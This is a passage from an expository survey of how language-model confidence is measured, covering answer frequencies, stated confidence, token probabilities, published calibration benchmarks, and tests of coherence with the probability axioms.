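This work partly answers Keeling and Street's complaint that nobody has explained why answer frequencies should reveal credences. It gives a reason why a base model's answer frequencies match its accuracy, and suggests that the model has information about its own likely answers before it writes them. However, the training penalty depends on what writers wrote. If 70% of writers repeat the myth about the brain, reducing the penalty moves the frequency of that answer towards 0.7, however they phrase it. Nakkiran and colleagues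 therefore expect their prediction to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Grouping answers by meaning removes the effect of wording, but the frequencies still depend on what people write. This does little harm on trivia and school mathematics, because most published answers are right.

### "My answer is right"

Researchers can also ask a model how confident it is in an answer it has given. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the definition of calibration for yes/no questions applies, with "this answer is right" as the event.

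The number a model writes out is a random sample. Keeling and Street point out that a model might say 95% on one run and 93% on the next, so a single report can't be its credence. They allow that the typical value over many runs might be a better guide. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that two ratings of the same answer had a correlation of 0.63, so one rating accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the other.

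Stated confidence can also depend on things that have little to do with whether the answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models trained for conversation are significantly more confident in an answer when a prompt presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer. They add that stated confidence depends both on whether the model has information about its uncertainty and on whether it puts that information into words accurately. A failure in either could make the stated number poorly calibrated.

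### Confidence in a response and confidence in being able to answer

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes response calibration, which concerns how likely a given answer is to be right, from capability calibration, which concerns how likely the model is to get a question right. The two can differ because a language model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. They are the same for an image classifier that always gives the same answer to the same picture.

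Let μ be the proportion of a model's responses to a question that are correct. If the correct answer is "Fincher" and the model gives it in 70% of runs, μ is 0.7. The ideal confidence in a particular response is 1 if that response is "Fincher" and 0 if it is "Tarantino". The ideal confidence in the model's ability to answer the question is 0.7 whichever response it gives.

If a model reports confidence s before answering, and we then check one response, its expected Brier score on that question has the same two terms as a weather forecaster's:

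(s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

Yang and colleagues use only the first term to measure capability calibration, because the second comes only from randomness in the responses.

The capability score is stricter than the calibration measures discussed so far. The model that always says 0.7, and is right on 90% of geography questions and 50% of medicine questions, has an ECE of 0. If those are also its success rates on each individual question in the two subjects, its capability score is 0.04. To score 0, it would have to report its success rate correctly for every question. Researchers can measure this score only because they can ask a model the same question repeatedly, which they can't do with a day's weather. Yang and colleagues drew 100 responses to each question to estimate μ.

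Their results show that a single response can be a poor guide to a model's success rate on a question. When they tested one small model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on TriviaQA, the questions for which one sampled response was wrong had success rates ranging from 0 to 1. They also asked three models to state their confidence in a question before answering it, on seven sets of questions. On every set, gpt-oss-20b did better than it would have done by always saying 50%, while Qwen3-8B did worse than that baseline on four.

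A system might use its confidence in a response to decide whether to rely on it, and its confidence in being able to answer to decide whether to try at all, or to try again. If μ is 0.3, four independent attempts will produce at least one right answer with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76, which is useful if there is a way to recognise a right answer. A person can hold both credences at different values. For example, a student may think that she usually gets questions like this wrong but be sure that she has got this one right. A researcher who asks a model for "its confidence" without saying which kind may get a number that is a good estimate of only one of them.

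Nakkiran and colleagues measure semantic confidence as the frequency of the most common answer, and compare it with whether that answer is right. This fits neither definition exactly. In the example of the mathematics questions where 30 of 50 attempts succeed, 0.6 is exactly the right credence that the next attempt will succeed, but much too low a credence in the most common answer.

### Describing a coin and flipping it

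Experiments with coins show some of the clearest disagreements between signals. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models the probability that a biased coin lands heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The models' probabilities for the heads and tails tokens were far from those in the prompt. The models came much closer when they described the distribution in words or wrote out a sequence of 30 flips. Adjusting the temperature also reduced the error, which suggests that the token scores contained some of the right information in an exaggerated form.

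Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, found that Llama-3.1-70B was good at rejecting wrong claims about which coin had produced a set of 100 flips, but poor at producing flips itself. They tried 101 probabilities from 0 to 1. When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, the frequency of 1s was off by about 0.25 on average. When the prompt gave the probabilities of both outcomes, the average error was about 0.12. The best wording differed from model to model.

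Newer models have the same difficulty. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to choose one of four computer servers to inspect, each with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times. Gemini-3.1 Pro chose one particular server only about once in a thousand requests. Further training seems to make the problem worse. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit, the Qwen3-8B base model gave each digit a probability between 5% and 14%, while the further-trained version gave a single digit about 66%.

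The model could have copied the 70% from the prompt, so stating it doesn't show that 70% is the model's real credence or that the token probabilities distort it. Meister and colleagues' main experiment is more informative, because models had to estimate how groups such as Democrats or Republicans would answer survey questions. The researchers measured the distance between the estimated and actual distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-4 stated the distribution, the average distance was 0.23. For its token probabilities the distance was 0.55, worse than the 0.36 for treating all the answers as equally popular. Temperature scaling reduced the token probabilities' distance to 0.27.

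Failing to simulate coin flips is also different from being wrong about the odds. People are bad at producing random sequences even when they know the odds. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, therefore distinguish between a failure to sample from a specified distribution and a mismatch between confidence and correctness. They also argue that all the kinds of miscalibration they describe come from models' inability to represent their own uncertainty. The coin experiments do not support this, since a model could represent the uncertainty and still lack a way to turn it into random choices.

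These results also count against using answer frequency as a measure of credence. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in heads and wants to guess correctly as often as possible. She should guess heads every time, which makes her right 70% of the time. If she guessed heads 70% of the time, she would be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Her answer frequency is 100%, although her credence is 0.7. Training that rewards correct answers likewise encourages a model to always give the answer it has the most credence in. When a model trained this way gives the same answer in 49 of 50 samples and is right 70% of the time, its answer frequency is badly calibrated, but we cannot infer that the model is overconfident.

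### When the signals disagree

The signals often differ on ordinary questions too. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the models' average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the confidence calculated from their token probabilities on the same questions. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarises a review by Steyvers and Peters, which found that stated confidence is generally less reliable and more overconfident than confidence based on token probabilities. But Kim and Kang list studies that reached different conclusions. One found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, another found token probabilities better for less common questions, and a third found agreement among sampled answers better than stated confidence.

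Some of these disagreements are only apparent, because the numbers are about different propositions. A model could give "ten" a probability of 0.7 as the next word in a passage about the brain, output a 3% probability for the myth that people use only ten percent of their brain, be 97% confident in its answer that they use all of it, and put its chance of answering correctly next time at 90%. A single coherent agent could hold all of these credences.

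The two signals conflict if they are about the same proposition. Suppose the normalised principle gives 0.95 for "Fincher directed *Fight Club*", and the model's stated confidence in it is 60%. At most one of these numbers is the model's credence. Choosing the better calibrated one would be a mistake, for the same reason that the doctor's credence in her new town was 0.6 and not 0.2. Choosing this way would also make the model's credence change whenever different test questions, or different text before the answer, made the other signal better calibrated.

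Looking inside the model may not settle the matter either. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that information about whether an answer is right and what confidence to state lie in directions of a model's internal activity that are at right angles to each other. Yang and colleagues found that a simple probe could predict a model's success rate from its activity before it had written a word, often better than the model's stated confidence did. So a model may have information about its reliability that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, but information that a probe can find may not affect anything the model does.

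A base model's token probabilities at the training temperature are the natural candidates for its credences about text. For propositions about the world, stated confidence and the probability of "Yes" both seem better candidates than answer frequency, at least after training that rewards correct answers. If a person says she is 60% sure but bets as though she were 95% sure, we usually go by her bets. Similarly, we can judge a model's credence by which number predicts whether it hedges, checks an answer or accepts a gamble. If one number predicts what the model says about its uncertainty and another predicts what it does, the model may not have a single credence in the proposition.

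## What published calibration figures test

Claims that language models can judge how confident to be usually rest on a few published results. The best-known ones, from 2022 and 2023, used the probabilities of answer letters in multiple-choice tests. Most later ones use the model's stated confidence.

### Answer letters

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters. They labelled the possible answers in each prompt (A), (B), (C) and so on, and recorded the probability a model gave to each letter. The largest model was well calibrated on MMLU and on BIG Bench, a collection of varied tasks. It did well even on TruthfulQA, though the researchers stress that a model has to see the options first. Calibration was poorer when models had to write out a whole option instead of a letter.

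The charts in that paper and its ECE figures test different things. The charts pool the probabilities of all the options, right and wrong, in ten bins of equal size. The ECE uses only the option with the highest probability, because that seemed to be the convention. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer 0.91 and each of three others 0.03, but the chosen answer is right 79% of the time and each of the others 7%. The gap is 0.12 for the chosen answer and 0.04 for each of the others, so the ECE is 0.12 but the average gap over all four options is 0.06. Pooling is also a weaker test than classwise calibration, because probabilities that are too high for option A can cancel probabilities that are too low for option D.

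One chart does test a single class. Kadavath and colleagues replaced option D in MMLU with "none of the above" and plotted calibration for D alone. With ordinary options, such a test can reveal only a bias towards a letter. After the change, D always meant that none of the other listed answers was right. Calibration for D became much worse, and even the largest model chose it too rarely. A model can therefore be well calibrated when it compares the listed answers but badly calibrated about whether any of them is right. This is a problem for treating the letter probabilities as credences, because a credence that George Washington was the first US president should not depend on which other answers a tester lists.

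The same researchers also asked models whether their own answers were true, and used the probability of "True" as the confidence score. This directly tests credences in "this answer is right". The probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50% without examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with 20 worked examples. But the examples came from the same task, so they may have helped partly by showing how often answers to such questions are right.

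To measure confidence before answering, Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to each model and trained it to predict the model's success rate, which they estimated from 30 answers per question. The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks, where they were mostly too low. To see whether the predictions reflected the model's own knowledge or just the difficulty of the question, they compared two models with different training data. The first model's average prediction was 46% on questions that only it got right and 41% on questions that only the second got right. The second model's averages were 48% on questions that only it got right and 41% on questions that only the first got right. So the predictions contain some information about the particular model, but not much.

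### Before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains two charts that people often cite as evidence that post-training damages calibration. The charts cover a subset of MMLU, of unstated size, and pool the probabilities of all four options. They give an ECE of 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model. If OpenAI calculated these errors from the pooled probabilities, the error for chosen answers alone may have been about twice as large, as in the example with 0.91 and 0.03.

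Another early result looked better for GPT-4. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and recorded the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. Where GPT-4's average probability was 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. This comparison tests confidence calibration in one bin near the top of the scale.

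Later work supports the finding about post-training but suggests that the damage depends on the method. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that training the model to imitate example answers did much less harm than direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the one marked as better. Some of the damage is also easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model they had trained with human feedback seemed very miscalibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three question sets. This suggests that the model's scores still contained information about how likely its answers were to be correct.

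Many models now reason in writing before they answer, which makes their letter probabilities harder to interpret. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Noam Michael and colleagues planned to compare letter probabilities with stated confidence. They found that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the probability of the letter C mostly reflects that sentence. For the three models whose token probabilities they could use, stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated than letter probabilities. The figures from 2022 and 2023 are therefore a poor guide to the letter probabilities of a model that reasons first.

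### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, about a quarter of them multiple-choice. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, asked models for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and published a calibration error beside each model's accuracy. To calculate the error, a program sorts the answers by stated confidence and divides them into bins of about 100. With n_m answers in bin m and n in total,

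RMS calibration error = √( Σ_m (n_m/n) × (acc_m − conf_m)² ).

Root mean square (RMS) calibration error is never smaller than the ordinary binned ECE for the same bins, because squaring gives large gaps more weight. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, uses the same calculation. Chance has little effect on the published scores, since a perfectly calibrated model with confidences near 50% would have a measured error of only about 5%.

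The eight models in the original paper had calibration errors between 73% and 89%. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces later scores from the official leaderboard, dated February 2026. The last column of this table gives the approximate calibration error of a model that had the same accuracy but always claimed 100% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
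|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 97% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 92% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |

Calibration errors have fallen a long way, but much of the fall comes from higher accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error is 39 points lower than GPT-4o's, but only 4 points lower than it would be if the model were always certain. For GPT-4o, that gap was 8 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro show real progress, with gaps of about 20 points. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page listed Claude Fable 5's accuracy as 55.5% in August 2026. At that accuracy, a model that was always certain would have an error of about 45%, lower than any in the table.

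The selection of questions also raises the calibration error. Humanity's Last Exam tested each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if they could answer it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 70% confidence, and 700 are right. If we keep only the 300 questions it got wrong, its confidence is still 70% but its accuracy is 0%, so its calibration error is 70%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that this selection partly explains the models' low accuracy. It also partly explains their high calibration error. Newer models weren't used in the selection, but they probably share some of the older models' mistakes.

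A high error on this exam is therefore weak evidence that a model's stated confidence isn't its credence. A model that hasn't been told how people chose the questions is in much the same position as the doctor in the new town. An expert who saw the questions might well notice that they were exceptionally hard and lower her confidence, so the missing information doesn't fully excuse the error. But the exam tests both whether a model makes that adjustment and whether it can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

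Wrong answer keys also make a model look overconfident when it confidently gives the right answer. The Wikipedia article cites an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

On its *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard page, Scale AI treats high calibration error combined with low accuracy as strong evidence that models confabulate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that calibration error does not measure hallucination. Calibration error concerns only the model's estimate of whether its answer is right, so a model that always answered correctly but stated 0% confidence would never hallucinate, yet would have a calibration error of 100%.

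### Hard and easy questions

Michael and colleagues preregistered a broader test of stated confidence. They tested 11 models, five of them reasoning models, on six sets of questions. After they removed unusable responses, 6,298 questions remained. They measured ECE with ten equal-width bins and an extra bin for answers with exactly 100% confidence.

On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. These averages combine overconfidence on some questions with underconfidence on others. Claude Sonnet 4 was 71% confident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, but got only 45% right. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, it was 83% confident and got 99% right. There were only 86 logic puzzles and 173 reading questions, but differences of 26 and 16 points are too large to be due to chance. Which questions are hard depends on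 the model. OpenAI's o3 got 97% of the same logic puzzles right and was underconfident, averaging 82% confidence.

One of the six sets, LifeEval, varies difficulty while keeping the subject the same. Given a person's sex and current minimum age, a model guesses the age at which the person will die and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the actual probability from US government life tables. Confidence rose less than the actual probability as the range widened from one year to 20. Average confidence went from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the actual probability went from 9.6% to 92.0%.

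People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. A common explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it responds too little when a task becomes harder or easier. Nobody takes the effect as a sign that people lack credences, so this kind of miscalibration is compatible with having them.

LifeEval supplies a probability for each question instead of a single right or wrong outcome, which makes it unusually informative. Stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the other models. The reasoning models' stated confidence therefore closely tracks differences between individual cases, which an ECE alone could not show. Some models may have memorized the life tables in training. An automated check found clear use of specific table values in 22% of responses, and in more than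 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers used only the responses with no sign of memorized values.

Another set, HaluEval, tests confidence in answers that the researchers supplied, although the prompt presents them as the model's own. Just over half the answers were right. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 96%, and o3's was 54%. Claude Sonnet 4's high confidence might reflect poor judgment of the answers or too much trust in work presented as its own, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

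For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers asked for a probability for every option and rescaled the numbers if they did not sum to 1, but they calculated calibration from the favoured option alone. The same responses could be used to check whether options given a probability of 10% are right 10% of the time. An even better check would be to measure calibration separately for the answers "true" and "false" on the 2,503 true/false questions. This would test top-label calibration, which amounts to full-distribution calibration when there are only two answers. It would also test something close to a credence in each statement, since a model that is 80% confident in the answer "false" presumably gives the statement itself a probability of 20%.

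### Other results since 2024

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. According to Hu and colleagues, the original study found that stated confidence was higher than accuracy for every model tested, and leading models have answered about half the questions correctly. Because the comparison again covers only the chosen answer, it supports the claim that models overrate their answers to obscure questions, but not any claim about their credences in the alternatives.

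Answer frequency can also be far higher than accuracy. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how consistently GPT-4.1-mini answered 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The model was right 54% of the time, and the ECE was 0.29. The AUROC was 0.75, so its answers still tended to be more consistent when they were right.

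*ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score instead of ECE. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 scored best among the models, at 0.103, and the single human tester scored 0.105. The tester was right 70.5% of the time, so a constant confidence of 70.5% would have scored about 0.21. The tester did much better than this because their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. *ConfidenceBench* describes Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated model, although the Brier score does not measure calibration alone.

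The benchmark includes questions that nobody could know the answer to. Models tended to state 25% confidence on these, as if guessing among four options, even when they were right far more often. They seem to have responded to the type of question with the conventional number for a guess, rather than estimating how likely their answer was to be right.

### What developers publish

Developers rarely publish calibration results with their models. In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reported on their examination of technical reports and model cards for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. All nine documents gave results on dozens of tests, but none of those results measured calibration. The GPT-4 report did include calibration, a practice that later releases did not follow.

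Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Their list does not include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so it cannot be used to tell whether the newest system cards differ. They want every benchmark to publish a calibration score beside its main result, and reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in the method.

### Which notions the figures test

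The last column of this table gives the proposition that each number could be a credence in, if it is a credence at all.

| Result | Confidence score | Notion and estimate | Questions | Proposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues, ECE | Probability of the chosen letter | Confidence calibration, 10 equal-mass bins | BIG Bench, MMLU and others | My answer is right |
| Kadavath and colleagues, option D | Probability of D | Classwise calibration for one class, binned | MMLU | None of the other options is right |
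| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Probability of every letter | All options pooled, binned | Subset of MMLU | This option is right |
| *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* | Probability of the chosen letter | Confidence calibration, binned | Medical licensing practice questions | My answer is right |
| Phan and colleagues | Stated confidence | Confidence calibration, RMS error in bins of about 100 | 2,500 | My answer is right |
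| Michael and colleagues | Stated confidence | Mostly confidence calibration, 11 bins | 6,298 in six sets | My answer, or the answer supplied, is right |
| SimpleQA | Stated confidence | Confidence compared with accuracy | 4,326 | My answer is right |
| *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* | Answer frequency | Confidence calibration, ECE | 12,032 | My most common answer is right |
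| *ConfidenceBench* | Stated confidence | Brier score, no bins | Questions in several categories, some unknowable | My answer is right |

Most of these results are binned estimates of confidence calibration, and none tests top-label or full-distribution calibration with more than two answers. Even in charts that pool every option, the upper half checks confidence calibration, because any probability above 0.5 must belong to the chosen answer.

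Some papers about methods for improving calibration report classwise ECE as well as confidence ECE. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) gives both for language models on multiple-choice tests, including one with 3,000 questions. But the classes are again only the answer letters, so a low classwise error does not show that the model has calibrated credences in the claims themselves.

### Deciding when to trust an answer

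There are good reasons for the usual practice. It requires only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks already provide both. It also lets testers compare very different tasks. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) applies the formula from Humanity's Last Exam to 398 problems in theoretical computer science, where a model writes a proof and states its confidence before an external verifier checks it. The event being predicted is that the verifier accepts the proof. Testing the whole distribution would be impossible, since nobody could list all the possible proofs.

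Confidence calibration also suits the common decision of whether to use a model's answer or ask a person. A company that uses only answers with at least 90% confidence needs to know how often those answers will be wrong, whether or not the model believes anything. For this purpose, the main weakness of the published figures is that the company's questions may be easier or harder than the test questions.

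Other practical decisions need more than the probability of a single answer. Hu and colleagues distinguish confidence in a specific answer, which helps people decide whether to accept it, from uncertainty over all the possible answers, which helps a system decide whether to abstain or use a tool. Suppose a program gives its diagnosis a probability of 0.6 for each of two patients. For one patient, the other 0.4 all goes to a single disease, and one further test could settle the diagnosis. For the other, it is spread over twenty diseases. An ECE does not distinguish the two cases, but a doctor would, and so would someone who wanted to describe the program's credences.

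Trust and credence also place different requirements on where the number comes from. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to their models and trained it to predict the chance of a right answer. When they put an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, the predicted chance rose from 18% to 78%. A user deciding whether to rely on the answer can use that number even though it comes from an added output. To call it the model's own credence, we would also want evidence that the same information affects what the model does. For example, the model might answer the question when it has the article and look for a source when it does not.

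## Tests of coherence and of use in decisions

A calibration test compares a system's numbers with what happened, but not with each other or with what the system does. The last two comparisons bear on whether the numbers are credences, and Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria of coherence and use require them.

### Calibrated on A and on not-A, but incoherent

Suppose a researcher asks a language model, in separate conversations, for the probability that a claim is true and the probability that it is false. The two answers need not sum to 1, whereas a two-class classifier rescales its outputs so that they do.

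| Share of cases | Probability given to A | Probability given to not-A | How often A is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 25% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 25% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 20% |

The model assigns 0.6 to A in the first two groups, where A is true in (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8)/0.75 = 60% of cases. It assigns 0.2 to A in the third group, where A is true in 20% of cases. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated on A, and the same calculation shows that it is on not-A too. Yet its numbers for A and not-A never sum to 1, since they sum to 1.2 in half of all cases and to 0.8 in the other half.

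If a model is calibrated on A, its average probability for A equals the frequency of A. The same holds for not-A. Since the two frequencies sum to 1, the model's probabilities for A and not-A must sum to 1 on average, but the two separate calibration tests don't require them to sum to 1 in each case.

Anyone who trades at the model's prices loses $0.20 on every case, whether or not A is true. In the first group she would pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true and another $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if A is false, so she would spend $1.20 to receive $1. In the other two groups she would sell both tickets for a total of $0.80 and owe $1.

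A tester can detect the problem only by grouping the cases by both numbers at once. Among cases with the pair (a, b), calibration requires A to be true in a fraction a of them and false in a fraction b. Since A is either true or false in every case, a + b must equal 1. This is full-distribution calibration applied to two answers that the model gave separately.

### Van Fraassen's argument for the probability axioms

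Calibration can also support the claim that degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability. The best-known argument for that claim is that someone who violates the laws will consider a set of bets fair even though it is certain to lose. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, argues from frequencies instead. He holds that an opinion is unreasonable if we can know in advance that nothing could vindicate it, and he takes vindication to be calibration.

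He first has to rule out accidental matches. Suppose that on each of 100 days a forecaster gives 0.3 to rain, 0.5 to "rain or snow" and 0.3 to "rain, snow or hail". It never rains, it snows on 50 days, and it hails on 10 others. Of her 200 forecasts of 0.3, 60 come true, which is 30%, and half of her forecasts of 0.5 come true. She is perfectly calibrated if we pool all her forecasts, although she thinks "rain, snow or hail" less likely than "rain or snow".

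Testing each proposition separately exposes this forecaster, but it would not expose the model that is calibrated on A and on not-A. Van Fraassen therefore adds a second restriction. When we test someone's opinions about one case, we may add only cases in which she gives each proposition in question the same probability as in the first. He then asks whether the frequencies in some possible collection of such cases could come as close as we like to her probabilities.

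If a person assigns probability 0.6 to both A and not-A, adding cases cannot bring her probabilities arbitrarily close to the frequencies. If A is true in a fraction f of the cases, her probabilities differ from the frequencies by |0.6 − f| and |0.6 − (1 − f)|. These gaps add up to at least 0.2, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more. Probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for not-A match the frequencies exactly if A is true in six cases out of ten. Van Fraassen proves more generally that a person's probabilities can come arbitrarily close to calibration in this sense if and only if they obey the probability axioms for finite combinations of propositions.

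The theorem is about possible frequencies, so coherent credences can still be badly calibrated on actual events, as the doctor's were in her new town. It also assumes that calibration is the right kind of success for a degree of belief. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce, 1998) describes the approach as on the right track but unsuccessful. People with incoherent credences still have credences, so it makes more sense to ask how incoherent a system is than whether it is perfectly coherent.

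### How far models depart from the axioms

Li, He and Li (2026) measured this for two systems in *Beyond Calibration: Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?* Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, answers a question with a probability instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is an open-weight language model, which they ran without step-by-step reasoning. They used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For example, a hypothesis might follow from a text, contradict it, or do neither. They asked ten questions about each text. For each label, they asked whether it was correct, whether it was incorrect, and whether one of the other two was correct. The remaining question asked which label applied.

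| | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, token probability | Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 1 of the sum for "X" and "not X" | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs in which both answers fell on the same side of 0.5, out of 480 | 32 | 200 | 57 |
| Average sum for the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

Jev was the most coherent of the three, but random variation in its answers explained only part of its error. Its answers varied slightly when Li and colleagues repeated a question, and a perfectly coherent system with that much variation would have missed by only about 0.013. Jev's advantage over Qwen's token probabilities remained when they compared only pairs in which both systems had given "X" a similar probability.

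Exactly one of the three labels applies to each text, so one third of the statements of the form "the label is X" are true. Jev gave these statements an average probability of 0.38, so Li and colleagues could show that its probabilities were too high overall without knowing any of the correct answers. A calibration test on the multiple-choice version would not have revealed this, because Jev's three probabilities always sum to 1 in that version.

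Qwen's token probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to less than 1 on average, while its stated probabilities summed to more than 1. For the label meaning that a hypothesis follows from the text, the token probability averaged 0.11 for "the label is X" and 0.42 for "the label is not X". Because the two scores erred in opposite directions, some of the incoherence must come from how researchers extract a number, so it would be rash to conclude that the model itself has no consistent view.

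The study used one wording for each kind of question, and Li and colleagues cite an audit of Jev in which a paraphrase changed the answers as much as a negation did. They also cite a study in which GPT-5 gave almost perfectly complementary answers to a claim and its negation, so the figures for Qwen do not represent language models in general. Coherence is also easy to achieve without knowledge, since a system that gives every label a probability of 1/3 and every denial 2/3 would pass all these checks without providing any information about the texts.

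### Whether a belief survives the model's other beliefs

The axioms also constrain how confident someone should be in one claim, supposing another is true. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns the same probability to Paris being in France and Oslo being in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo seems more fragile.

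They build on a proposal by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, that a belief should remain probable given anything the believer does not disbelieve. For a believed statement P and a threshold t, they count the other statements x that the model does not disbelieve and define

stability of P = (number of x for which P(P is true | x) > t) / (number of x).

If there are 200 such statements and P stays above the threshold given 150 of them, its stability is 0.75.

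Dies and colleagues obtained these probabilities from probes of the models' internal activity rather than by asking the models. They trained the probes to sort statements into true, false and neither, and did the same for conditional statements of the form "Given x, P". They tested 12 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters and release dates up to March 2025. Across models, the median average stability was 0.88 for statements about where cities are, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for what drugs treat. The probability of a statement on its own typically accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability.

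No model's probabilities satisfied every coherence constraint for more than 0.21% of the pairs of statements in any subject. But the typical distance from coherence was small. Moving each probability by about 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for drugs and 6.2 for definitions would have made them coherent. An all-or-nothing test of coherence would therefore have been misleading. Small changes can still matter here, as Dies and colleagues point out, because they may move a probability across the threshold.

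To test whether stability affects behaviour, they paired statements that had similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each was true, had a simulated user disagree three times, and recorded how much the probability of the original answer moved. On average, it moved more for the less stable statement in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%). The differences were small, with medians between 0.011 and 0.026, and the confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single result.

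The probabilities in this study come from probes that researchers trained on labelled statements and then calibrated, so they may partly reflect the probes' training. The experiment with the disagreeing user is some evidence that the probabilities also capture something that affects the model's answers. High stability is not always good, though, because a false belief that survived every correction would be very stable.

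### Could the stated probability be the belief behind the choice?

Credences should help to explain behaviour such as giving way to an objection, but above all they should help to explain decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease and then, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. They do not assume they know the model's preferences, but if the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, two conditions should still hold.

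The first is sufficiency, which means that among cases with the same stated probability, the model's action should give no further information about the outcome. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 of the patients, of whom 24 have it, while only 6 of the other 60 do. The stated probability is perfectly calibrated, but the model's decisions must use information missing from it, because they separate patients with a 60% risk from patients with a 10% risk.

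The second condition, monotonicity, requires choices to shift systematically as the stated probability changes. Let q_a(p) be how often the model chooses action a when it states probability p, and let d_a be how much better that action is, by the model's own preferences, if the patient has the disease than if not. As p rises, the sum

Σ_a q_a(p) × d_a

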